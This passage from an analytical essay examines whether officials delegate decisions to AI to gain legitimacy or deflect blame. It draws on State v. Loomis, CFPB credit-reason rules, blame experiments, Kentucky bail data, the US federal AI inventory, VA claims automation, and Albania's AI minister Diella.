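A procedure may protect officials merely by looking impersonal. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) distinguishes between whether power over people is morally justified and whether the public believes it is. It argues that people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because these systems give an illusion of objectivity and people question them less as they become part of daily life. Stone and Mittelstadt consider this a danger. But whether an institution has weak legitimacy depends on what outsiders believe, so their beliefs may be enough to explain why it delegates, even if they are mistaken.

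In many cases, the objection also compares AI with the wrong alternative. An agency that buys an AI system is often replacing an examiner's judgment, which nobody can inspect either. A claimant can ask the examiner for reasons but cannot check that they are the real ones.

Other evidence could also partly replace a published rule. A validation study compares a tool's predictions with what later happened, and an agency can publish the results even if the formula is secret. A log records the facts and the system version behind each result, so an auditor can rerun a disputed case. But a validation study may show that a tool ranks most people correctly, which is little help to a claimant who thinks the tool got her case wrong. A log may show that the agency treated her file like everyone else's without showing that the treatment made sense. With a published formula, she could check her total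 and dispute the points it assigns.

### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three kinds of risk from one to ten, and Loomis's scores were high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's record under supervision. Loomis received consecutive sentences that included six years in prison.

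Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how it had produced the scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court noted that the report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including 12 arrests, and that he could have corrected any mistakes. He could also have argued that other information showed the scores were wrong.

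Unlike a published rule, this let Loomis check the facts in the report but not how they affected his score. If the report had listed 12 arrests when there were 11, he could have corrected the number, but he couldn't have worked out whether the error had changed his score.

The validation studies were inconclusive. New York had found the accuracy of COMPAS satisfactory. In California, a 2007 report found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found that its general scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but its violence scale did not. (This measure is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so random guessing would score 0.5.) The news organisation ProPublica had reported that in one Florida county, COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate a defendant as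 high risk if the defendant was black than if the defendant was white. Northpointe disputed this. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own population. The justices declined to endorse any of this research and ordered that future reports warn judges about the secrecy, the missing Wisconsin study, the concerns about race and the need to keep the tool up to date.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court also restricted how judges can use a COMPAS score. They can't use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reprints the ruling's closing paragraphs, which require judges to explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according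 to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

Secrecy therefore didn't stop the state from using the tool, which is some support for the idea that officials can do without a readable rule. But the tool didn't give judges the defence that Porter's officials wanted. A federal examiner who followed the parole guidelines was spared much of the explaining, whereas a Wisconsin judge who agrees with COMPAS can use the score to support an explanation but still has to give independent reasons.

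This requirement is probably easy to meet, because a judge who relied almost entirely on COMPAS could still list the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. Loomis's judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores, but nobody can check that.

The justices shared some of the distrust of judgment that Porter describes. They complained that officials often left questions about treatment and supervision to "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice", and they wanted judges to have better information. They distrusted intuition enough to let judges consider a secret score, but they still wanted judges to make the decision.

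### Lenders and the duty to give reasons

American lenders have faced a stricter test than Wisconsin's judges, who can follow a score and give other reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons lenders give rejected borrowers must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A lender that relies on a score therefore has to explain the score itself.

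The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied this duty to AI in 2022. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a denial. In the accompanying announcement (CFPB, 2022), the bureau's director said that such companies were "not absolved of their legal responsibilities". *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), by the law firm Cooley, explained that using a model may be illegal if the lender can't say why it rejected someone. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from the regulation's sample checklist if those were not the real ones.

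A lender can still use a complex model if it can work out the reasons for a decision afterwards. One way is to change one fact at a time and see how much the score changes. Suppose an applicant scores 590 and needs 620. She would score 630 with an average applicant's debts, and 605 with an average applicant's length of credit history, so the lender names her debts as the main reason. If the lender compared her with recently approved borrowers instead, most of whom have very long credit histories, its main reason might be her short history. Someone at the lender or its supplier has to use judgment to choose the comparison, but the applicant sees only the result, so here too the procedure looks more mechanical than it is.

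CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew during a review, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal an act or a regulation, so lenders' duty to give reasons did not end. But the bureau no longer has guidance in force saying that complexity is no excuse, and some lenders may take more risks with models they can't explain.

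The two examples suggest that how far an opaque system protects an institution depends on which explanations courts and regulators will accept. The Wisconsin justices accepted a human explanation in place of the machine's, but the credit rules don't allow that substitution. Lenders therefore have a reason to avoid models they cannot explain, however accurate those models are.

### Do people blame officials less when a machine was involved?

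Officials answer to courts, but also to voters, the press and the people they decide about, and these groups may care less than courts do about how a system works. An official could gain a lot if these groups treated a machine's mistake as bad luck. Researchers have tested whether people do this in experiments where a decision turns out badly and only the machine's role varies.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether to use their own answers or delegate. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the participants did. One of the ten answers, drawn at random, determined whether a third person got extra money. That person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units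 (€4), and had to say in advance what they would do in each possible case.

The table gives the average change in pay after a wrong answer.

| Available delegate | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | +7.29 units | +8.26 units | 0.97 (*p* = 0.559) |
| Algorithm | +8.53 units | +12.96 units | 4.43 (*p* = 0.041) |

People who delegated to the algorithm got about 44 cents more after a failure than people who failed on their own, while delegating to a person made almost no difference. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if delegation had no effect.

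Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people escape punishment, but their evidence is thin. To show that a machine protects people better than a human delegate, they would have to compare the difference they found for machines with the one they found for human delegates. The gap between the two is 3.46 units, or about 35 cents, and they report no direct test of it. One result can fall just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and another well above it even if the two do not reliably differ.

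The legal scholar Harry Surden has argued that a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score could face a backlash if that person commits another crime, so following the score is safer. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), a larger study that used a situation closer to public life. It consisted of two pre-registered experiments, with hypotheses recorded before the analysis. Respondents read about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation. The driver then kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend probation or prison, and the judge agrees or disagrees.

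The first experiment pooled two US samples, with 923 and 1,842 respondents, who rated how much they blamed the judge. When the judge had followed the algorithm's recommendation of probation, respondents blamed the judge more than when there had been no advice, by about 9% of the scale. When the judge had ignored its recommendation of prison, the increase was about 6%. These effects were small, with standardised sizes between 0.16 and 0.28 across the different kinds of advice, and they did not change whether respondents would vote for the judge. The effect of advice did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the probation officer. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge.

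In the second experiment, with 1,423 respondents, the algorithm made no significant difference to the average amount of blame. The results suggest that following it didn't reduce blame because some respondents thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm had failed to exercise independent judgment, and blamed the judge more. One wrote that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues advise caution about this explanation because the statistical method behind it can point to the wrong cause.

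The study's design limits what it can show about delegation. The algorithm only gave advice, so the results may not apply to an agency that lets a system decide. The judge's mistake was always releasing someone dangerous, so the study did not test blame for imprisoning someone harmless. The average respondent's judgment may also be the wrong one to measure, since Porter's engineers had to satisfy committees and rival agencies. Respondents who trusted experts most blamed a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice about 33% more than those who trusted experts least did. If legislators and senior officials resemble the more trusting group, Surden's warning could apply to them but not to the public.

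*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch experiment in which the 2,483 people surveyed held a public organisation no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by an employee. Feier and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm. Both findings can be true, because someone may be less angry at a machine than at a prejudiced official and still expect the agency to answer for the discrimination.

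The Dutch respondents held the organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if it had bought it. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to use a supplier. The supplier may also claim trade secrecy, as Northpointe did, which could make the system harder to check.

### Wanting to shift the blame

Officials might delegate in the hope of avoiding blame, even if this rarely works. The evidence that they have this hope is stronger than the evidence that delegating protects them.

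Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a real moral choice. The options were a $5 donation to provide a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation to provide vitamin A for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate, without ever learning the result. In the first experiment, whose participants were mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In the second, which used representative German and American samples, 27.8% delegated to an AI and 18.3% to another participant.

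The second experiment also varied whether the choice was real or hypothetical. Making the choice real raised delegation to AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who delegated reported feeling an average of 0.76 points less responsible on a five-point scale, and a further 0.24 points less if they delegated to an AI.

Participants who could delegate to AI also rated its ability to make moral decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of five) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). The ratings did not change among participants whose delegate was a person. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people persuade themselves that an AI is competent when they want to hand it a difficult choice. An official could do the same in good faith and then describe buying the AI as a way to improve accuracy, so stated motives are weak evidence of why an institution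 delegates.

When participants in the first experiment explained their choice, those who had delegated to AI mentioned a better decision more often (44%) than a wish to hand over responsibility (19%). Those who had delegated to a person mentioned a better decision less often (4%) than a wish to hand over responsibility (44%). Hüholt and Szech's theory of self-persuasion can explain this difference, but so can the simpler possibility that people thought the AI would choose better.

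Most participants in these experiments still made the choice themselves, and nobody outside could punish them for it. The experiments therefore measure relief from a private sense of responsibility, which may be weaker or stronger than an official's fear of a hostile hearing. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller 2022) found less enthusiasm for delegating in an experiment that asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to decide on promotions or dismissals. Participants were somewhat more inclined to give an algorithm dismissals than promotions, but this depended on whether they had tested the algorithm first and how far they trusted it. Their dislike of algorithms generally outweighed their wish to avoid blame.

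Feier and colleagues' participants did not seem to be seeking protection from blame. When the delegate was an algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Those who expected to have made many mistakes on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, whether to an algorithm or a person. Participants thus did not use protection that may have existed, whereas people in the moral-choice experiments sought relief without any sign that others would excuse them.

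### What bail judges in Kentucky did

Field evidence comes from bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges see a risk assessment before they decide whether a defendant can go home to await trial. Ozer and colleagues report that, according to a study by the economist Alex Albright, judges were about 50% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases when the assessment came with a lenient recommendation. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 40 of 100 such cases, for example, they would be lenient in about 60.

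Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from some of the blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can point out that the system advised release. This fits the behaviour well, but judges may also follow a recommendation because it saves time or persuades them when they are unsure. The study records what judges did before anything went wrong, so it can't show whether they escaped criticism afterwards. If Ozer and colleagues are right about public opinion, the judges may have been wrong to expect voters to blame them any less.

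The legal scholar Megan Stevenson had earlier studied Kentucky over a longer period, using more than a million criminal cases. In 2011 the state made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits.

The two studies are compatible, since a recommendation can sway close cases without transforming the whole system. Together they suggest that the prospect of protection from blame affects judges but doesn't make them give up their discretion permanently. Judges are a hard test for the weak-legitimacy explanation because they have high standing and the legal power to disagree. A claims examiner whose manager counts departures from the software would probably find it harder to return to old habits. Ozer and colleagues repeat a magazine's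 account of a school therapist who thought he was unlikely to contradict an AI system that had flagged a student as suicidal, because he might be liable if he was wrong. Fear of liability can discourage disagreement even if the public would forgive a mistake.

### Do people prefer a machine to a biased official?

Delegating decisions to AI might also help distrusted officials before anything goes wrong, if the people affected would rather have a machine decide. Porter's account suggests that these people would, at least when they suspect officials of favouritism.

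Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, first asked 118 people to imagine applying for a job with a human manager or an AI making the decision. Participants rated the AI as more impartial on average, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). Yet more than three quarters chose the human, and participants generally thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. One complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". In two further experiments, the researchers led participants to expect a human decision-maker to be biased for or against them.

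In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens worth real money through luck, effort and talent. They then chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the tokens between them and a partner. In one version, the person deciding knew which of two paintings the participant and the partner each preferred. Earlier studies had found that even a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group.

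| Experiment | What participants knew about the human | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claudy and colleagues, job application | Nothing about bias | 23% |
| Claudy and colleagues, jobs, layoffs, loans and university places | Biased in their favour | 37% |
| | Biased, direction unknown | 63% |
| | Biased against them | 81% |
| Claudy and colleagues, retail job | Their profession respects them | 19% |
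| | Their profession looks down on them | 41% |
| Chugunova and Luhan, sharing earnings | No information about paintings | 63% |
| | Shares their taste but not their partner's | 63% |
| | Shares their partner's taste but not theirs | 65% |

Suspicion of bias had a large effect in Claudy and colleagues' experiments but none in Chugunova and Luhan's, probably because Claudy and colleagues told participants outright that the human was biased or that others looked down on them, while Chugunova and Luhan only gave the human a possible reason to be biased. Chugunova and Luhan's participants may not have believed that someone would take their money because of a painting. A claimant whose state has just lost a lawsuit over biased examiners is closer to the situation of Claudy and colleagues' participants, although those participants had nothing at stake.

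The baseline preferences differ too, with most people choosing the human for a job application and the algorithm for sharing money. The kind of task may explain this. Claudy and colleagues cite 2019 research by Castelo and two co-authors, which found that people trust algorithms more for tasks that seem to need rational thought than for tasks that seem to need intuition or emotional intelligence. An agency could therefore expect less resistance to automating a calculation of income than to automating a judgment about pain. None of these experiments involved bribery, so they don't directly show whether people who suspect corruption would react like those who suspect prejudice.

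People who prefer a machine in advance may still be dissatisfied with what it decides. Chugunova and Luhan's participants were slightly happier with human decisions, even though most had chosen the algorithm. They particularly disliked decisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness, which made up 13% of the algorithm's decisions and 3% of the humans'.

People who expect favourable treatment have reason to prefer a human decision-maker. In Claudy and colleagues' study, 63% of participants kept the human decision-maker when that person was biased in their favour. An agency's critics may therefore welcome AI decisions even if the people who regularly benefit from the agency oppose them.

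### Which parts of the explanation hold

The weak-legitimacy explanation makes several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The best-supported claim is that AI seems more impartial than people, even to those who would rather have a human decide. People also turn to a machine when they have good reason to think a human would be biased against them. General distrust of government may not be enough to cause this, so an agency accused of bias in a specific kind of decision is a better candidate for early delegation than one that is just unpopular.

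It is also plausible that decision-makers want relief from responsibility. Hüholt and Szech's participants felt less responsible after delegating, and Kentucky's judges behaved as if they expected some protection from blame. But the explanation also requires that distrusted officials want this relief more than trusted ones do, and nobody has yet shown that.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that using AI shifts blame. An institution has reason to prefer a less accurate AI for high-stakes decisions only if the AI's errors bring it less blame than an official's would. The large experiments found no such reduction, and respondents in one of them blamed the judge slightly more for following an algorithm. Agencies that buy a system from a supplier may avoid more blame than those that build one. Courts and regulators can remove much of the remaining protection by requiring reasons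 for decisions, as they did for Wisconsin's judges and American lenders.

Officials can adopt a defence even if it works badly, as the Army engineers did. So if AI does not protect officials, the explanation can still predict who delegates first, but it gives less reason to expect that they will be glad they did.

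## Which institutions are handing decisions to AI now?

Every year the US government publishes a list of the ways its agencies use AI. For 2025, agencies reported 3,611 uses and labelled 445 of them high-impact. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 215 of the 445 belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Most of the listed uses are not delegated decisions, so these counts alone don't show which agencies delegate first.

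### What the federal inventory counts

Reports published in the same month give different growth rates for the inventory because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) compare the 3,611 uses with 1,757 in 2024, an increase of 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%, and its other figures imply a 2024 total of about 2,133. Both percentages are correct for their starting points, which differ by about 376 uses. None of these reports explains the difference, but late additions to the 2024 list could account for it.

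NASA also distorts the trend. Its reported AI uses rose from 18 to 425 after it started including research projects that it used to leave out. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the growth rate falls to about 51% when measured from the higher starting total, or 83% from the lower one.

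The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report their AI uses to the federal inventory, and other agencies can leave out national security work. The inventory also omits whatever Elon Musk's DOGE project did with AI. That second omission matters because DOGE linked AI to staff cuts, and an agency that has lost its examiners has a strong reason to let software make their decisions.

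Agencies had deployed or piloted only about half of the listed uses (1,818) and had retired another 9%. Most of the rest had not started. The entries also vary in size. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages as separate uses, and some listed the same tool several times because several offices had it.

Even the high-impact label is a poor guide to whether an agency has handed a decision to AI. VA's high-impact uses include a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres, neither of which has to decide anyone's case. Two offices in the Department of Justice listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, but only one called it high-impact. PATTERN predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who can leave prison early. It does much the same job as the parole board's score did in the 1970s.

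The label depends on whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision, which explains some of the inconsistency. Brookings matched uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine that the Department of Justice uses for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label. Agencies first presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would rather ask whether AI plays any part in making the decision, because that is easier to establish.

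Friedler's test would cover more systems, but it would also treat a tool that sorts documents the same as one that issues denials. Neither test requires an agency to publish how often its staff change the AI's results, and outsiders would need that number to tell whether the agency has handed its decisions to the AI.

### Large agencies and cautious officials

The biggest agencies list the most uses, and their lead is growing.

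| Agency size | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses, 2024 | Average uses, 2025 | Share of all uses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 employees) | 13 | 114 | 211 | 76% |
| Midsize (1,000–14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 | 22% |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2% |

This roughly fits the cost explanation, since a large agency can spread the price of a system over more cases. But large agencies also have more offices that can each add an entry. If one agency has 50,000 employees and 211 uses, and another has 500 employees and five uses, the small agency has more than twice as many uses per employee.

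The number of uses is also a poor measure of the number of decisions. Brookings counts 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing. These are 52% of the agency's uses, which implies a total of about 33. The agency receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year. NASA lists about 13 times as many uses but decides very few cases about members of the public.

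Law enforcement accounts for 170 AI uses at the Department of Justice (54% of its list) and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security (36%). Health and medical services account for 166 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (45%) and 89 at the Department of Health and Human Services (20%). Decisions in these fields can do serious harm, so agencies are at least not confining AI to office work.

Brookings says that a risk-averse culture slows adoption, as do a shortage of technical staff, difficult procurement and funding, and low public trust in AI. Technologists who don't expect support from their superiors may choose a safer, more conventional approach. Those who had successfully expanded pilot projects stressed the value of a supervisor who let them experiment, and White House directives often gave them cover.

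These officials seem to hold back from using AI, which counts against a simple version of the weak-legitimacy explanation. Under that version, officials who fear criticism delegate to protect themselves, so a fearful agency should adopt AI early. Officials may instead expect an AI failure to bring them at least as much blame as an employee's mistake, and the larger experiments on blame suggest they would be right. Their need for cover is consistent with this, because an order from the president gives them somebody else to blame.

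The finding rests partly on 11 interviews with current and former federal employees, many of them technologists, who might see other people's caution as an obstacle. It also concerns AI in general, and an official who hesitates to give staff a chatbot might still welcome a system that handles controversial cases for her. General distrust of the federal government can't explain the order of adoption either, since the 16% of Americans who say they usually trust it are judging all of its agencies together.

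### Veterans' disability claims

VA's backlog grew after Congress passed the PACT Act in 2022, which made millions of veterans eligible for benefits for illnesses linked to toxic substances. VA counts a claim as backlogged after 125 days. The backlog fell from more than 400,000 claims in March 2024 to about 70,000 by the summer of 2026, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*. The average time to process a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 days by April 2026, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). U.S. Medicine later put the average at 77 days.

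The main tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is Automated Decision Support, part of a $485 million contract with IBM. According to The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, the tool sorts through a veteran's file and federal records and compiles a summary sheet for the employee who decides the claim. VA has extended it to more than 170 diagnostic codes. Paul Shute, a former VA official who directed benefits automation, said that gathering evidence, making sense of it and then giving the veteran a decision took about 86% of the time a claim was pending, and that making the decision was one of the quickest parts.

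On paper, this is mostly the first degree of delegation, in which AI summarises and a person decides. But Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress that the screens also show employees which requirements a veteran has met. For example, the tool can check whether a sailor served within 12 nautical miles of a qualifying area. An employee who accepts that answer without opening the service record has let the software settle one question in the claim, even if she still decides the outcome.

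The tool had serious faults at first. VA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found in 2023 that the tool missed relevant information and failed to recognise duplicate evidence, which led to inaccurate decisions. *Automating The Backlog* (2025) reports errors in about 27% of reviewed records. VA says it has since improved the system, and the watchdog accepted its progress in December 2025. Jason Anderson, who decided claims at VA until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool let him process more claims but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had missed.

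Complaints have continued since then. At a hearing in April 2026, Representative Maxine Dexter submitted a decision that cited Google and appeared to contain AI-generated text. In July, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, warned that employees can spend so much time correcting AI's mistakes that their jobs become harder. The employees Hogan reported on in November described the same problem.

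VA replies that accuracy is improving. Devlin told Congress in April that it was above 94%, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy answered that only 83.31% of claims were accurate. The two figures measure different things. VA's preferred rate counts each medical issue separately, whereas the lower rate counts a claim as wrong if any part of it is wrong. If *a* is the accuracy per issue, *n* is the number of issues in a claim, and errors are independent:

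*accuracy per claim = aⁿ*

A rate of 94% per issue works out to about 83% per claim when a claim has three issues (0.94³ ≈ 0.83), so both figures can be right. The rate per issue helps managers find which conditions cause trouble, while the rate per claim is closer to what a veteran with three conditions wants to know.

Accuracy per claim had also risen, from a low of about 79% in 2024. Lawyers and veterans' groups could still see more mistakes, because VA processed three million claims in the 2025 fiscal year, and at 83% accuracy about half a million of them would contain an error. An official in the inspector general's office also told NOTUS that the office's auditors find a higher error rate than VA does, because VA checks its own work against a limited list.

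Other figures are more worrying. Internal data obtained by NOTUS show that VA denied 35% of claims in fiscal 2024, 38% in 2025 and 39% in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter it completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same quarter two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer. The number of pending "higher-level reviews", a step before a formal appeal, doubled after January 2025. Devlin says the appeal rate has held steady at about 11%, so some of this increase may come from the larger number of decisions.

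None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, because VA changed so much else at the same time. It had hired thousands of claims processors before 2025, and its claims inventory had already fallen by nearly half from its peak when the new administration arrived. VA then lost about 2,400 processors by NOTUS's count (a member of Congress put the loss at 2,700), made the remaining staff work overtime, and threatened to dismiss employees who missed their targets. Tired employees working under quotas would make more mistakes even if VA didn't use AI.

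The quota makes it more likely that human review becomes a formality. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, told NOTUS that some staff have an incentive to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve." That is one lawyer's impression, and neither he nor VA says how often employees correct the tool. Sign-off can also fail without AI. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) examines an allegation that an employee in Philadelphia had "blindly" approved hundreds of decisions a day.

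VA's acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that trained employees, not software, decide every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The department had planned a tool, Smart Ratings Recommendation, that would have proposed a disability rating for an employee to approve. That would have moved VA to the second degree of delegation. A spokesman told The War Horse that the tool was "paused indefinitely" and had no release date.

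### Survivors' claims that no employee reads

Orifici's assurance covers disability claims. VA also makes monthly payments to the families of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service, and since May 2020 software has granted some of these claims with nobody involved. The system scans documents such as the death certificate and the application, extracts the facts, and applies fixed rules. If a claim passes every rule, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and produces the letter to the family. If the claim fails at any point, it goes to an employee, because the software can't deny claims on its own.

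Whether this counts as AI depends on the definition, since the software follows rules that VA staff wrote. It is certainly delegation. VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that the software granted about 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024. The investigators examined 160 of them and found the following:

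| Problem | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision didn't list the evidence properly | 160 | Nearly all |
| Letter omitted findings in the family's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | At least 190 |

The evidence supported most of the grants, so the software usually reached the right result but explained it badly. The explanation matters because a favourable finding, for example that the claimant was the veteran's spouse, binds VA in later decisions about the same family. A widow who never receives that finding in writing may have trouble relying on it.

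The investigators estimated that at least 2% of decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. They took these figures from the bottom of the statistical range because the sample contained only nine such errors. Their central estimates are about 5% and $6.7 million. Improper payments include underpayments as well as payments to people who didn't qualify.

A fixed rule repeats its mistakes until somebody changes it. A VA analyst reported in April 2020 that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The responsible office closed the report that month without changing anything, and investigators found the same fault years later. Appeals are unlikely to reveal overpayments, because a family that receives too much money has little reason to complain.

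Congress had tried to prevent this arrangement. The PACT Act required VA to explain how its plan for new technology would follow principles including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should continue to make decisions. VA didn't disclose in its 2023 plan or its 2024 supplement that software was already granting survivors' claims by itself.

VA maintains that the automated decisions comply with the law, and it questioned how the investigators chose their sample. It agreed to revise its quality checks and to improve the letters by the end of October 2026, after moving to a new system. But it said that checks on software should never simply copy those for employees, which look for variation between people. This is a reasonable point about consistency, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the letters, which were consistently incomplete.

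A bill before Congress, H.R. 3854, would direct VA to expand its automated systems for processing claims and generating decision letters. Task & Purpose quotes an officer of Disabled American Veterans, a large veterans' organisation, who supports rule-based automation but wants human oversight strong enough to spot errors.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania looks like an ideal test of Porter's argument, because outsiders suspect its officials of favouritism in awarding public contracts. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) reports that prosecutors had charged 30 former senior officials in corruption-related cases and that Transparency International ranked the country 91st out of 182 on its corruption index. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister to oversee public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), a European Union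 research institute. The government said Diella would help fight corruption in public spending (Fortune, 2025).

Diella started as a virtual assistant that guided people through public services on the government's website. Its promotion made headlines around the world, but in its first speech to parliament it said it was there to help people, not to replace them.

More than a year later, the government does not say that Diella decides any tenders. In a speech published by the Media and Information Agency in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* in November 2026, Rama said that Albania was ready to start work on a new electronic procurement system. He said Diella was still "being prepared" to support the process and would assemble each company's documents from more than 40 public registers. He also expected it to oversee technical specifications, budget limits and the evaluation of bids.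 The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions.

The timetable has also been unclear. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to introduce AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. In October 2026, an Abc News headline, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, reported that she had promised it within the autumn. The later date seems more realistic, since work on the new system had barely begun in November.

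Rama defended procurement mainly with statistics, much as Porter's engineers defended their decisions. He complained that a few scandals had damaged the whole system's reputation. He said that contracts negotiated without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year, and that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures reflect how officials behaved before any AI took part, so they can't support the claim that AI will make officials more honest.

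Distrust could also undermine Diella, because a losing bidder would have to trust the people who built it and chose its data. The agency that created it is under investigation over allegedly rigged tenders, according to a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, relayed in 24 Orë's *OCCRP*. Brojka warns that a system trained on past contracts could learn to prefer bidders who had won through hidden corruption, and would then help make the results look legitimate.

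Other governments mostly use AI to prepare tenders or check them. A 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, found that 54% of the procurement systems it covered supported planning before a tender and 31% supported the tender itself. Brazil's federal auditors built a system called Alice to detect fraud, and researchers in Spain developed a public early-warning tool for suspicious contracts. Suspicion of officials also led to the use of AI in these cases, but officials still made the decisions, and the AI gave their critics more evidence.

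### Lenders, insurers, employers and courts

Most private firms don't have to publish an inventory, so the evidence about them comes from surveys, company reports and lawsuits. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. The survey doesn't distinguish using AI from delegating decisions to it, so a bank that writes its advertisements with AI counts the same as one that lets AI refuse loans.

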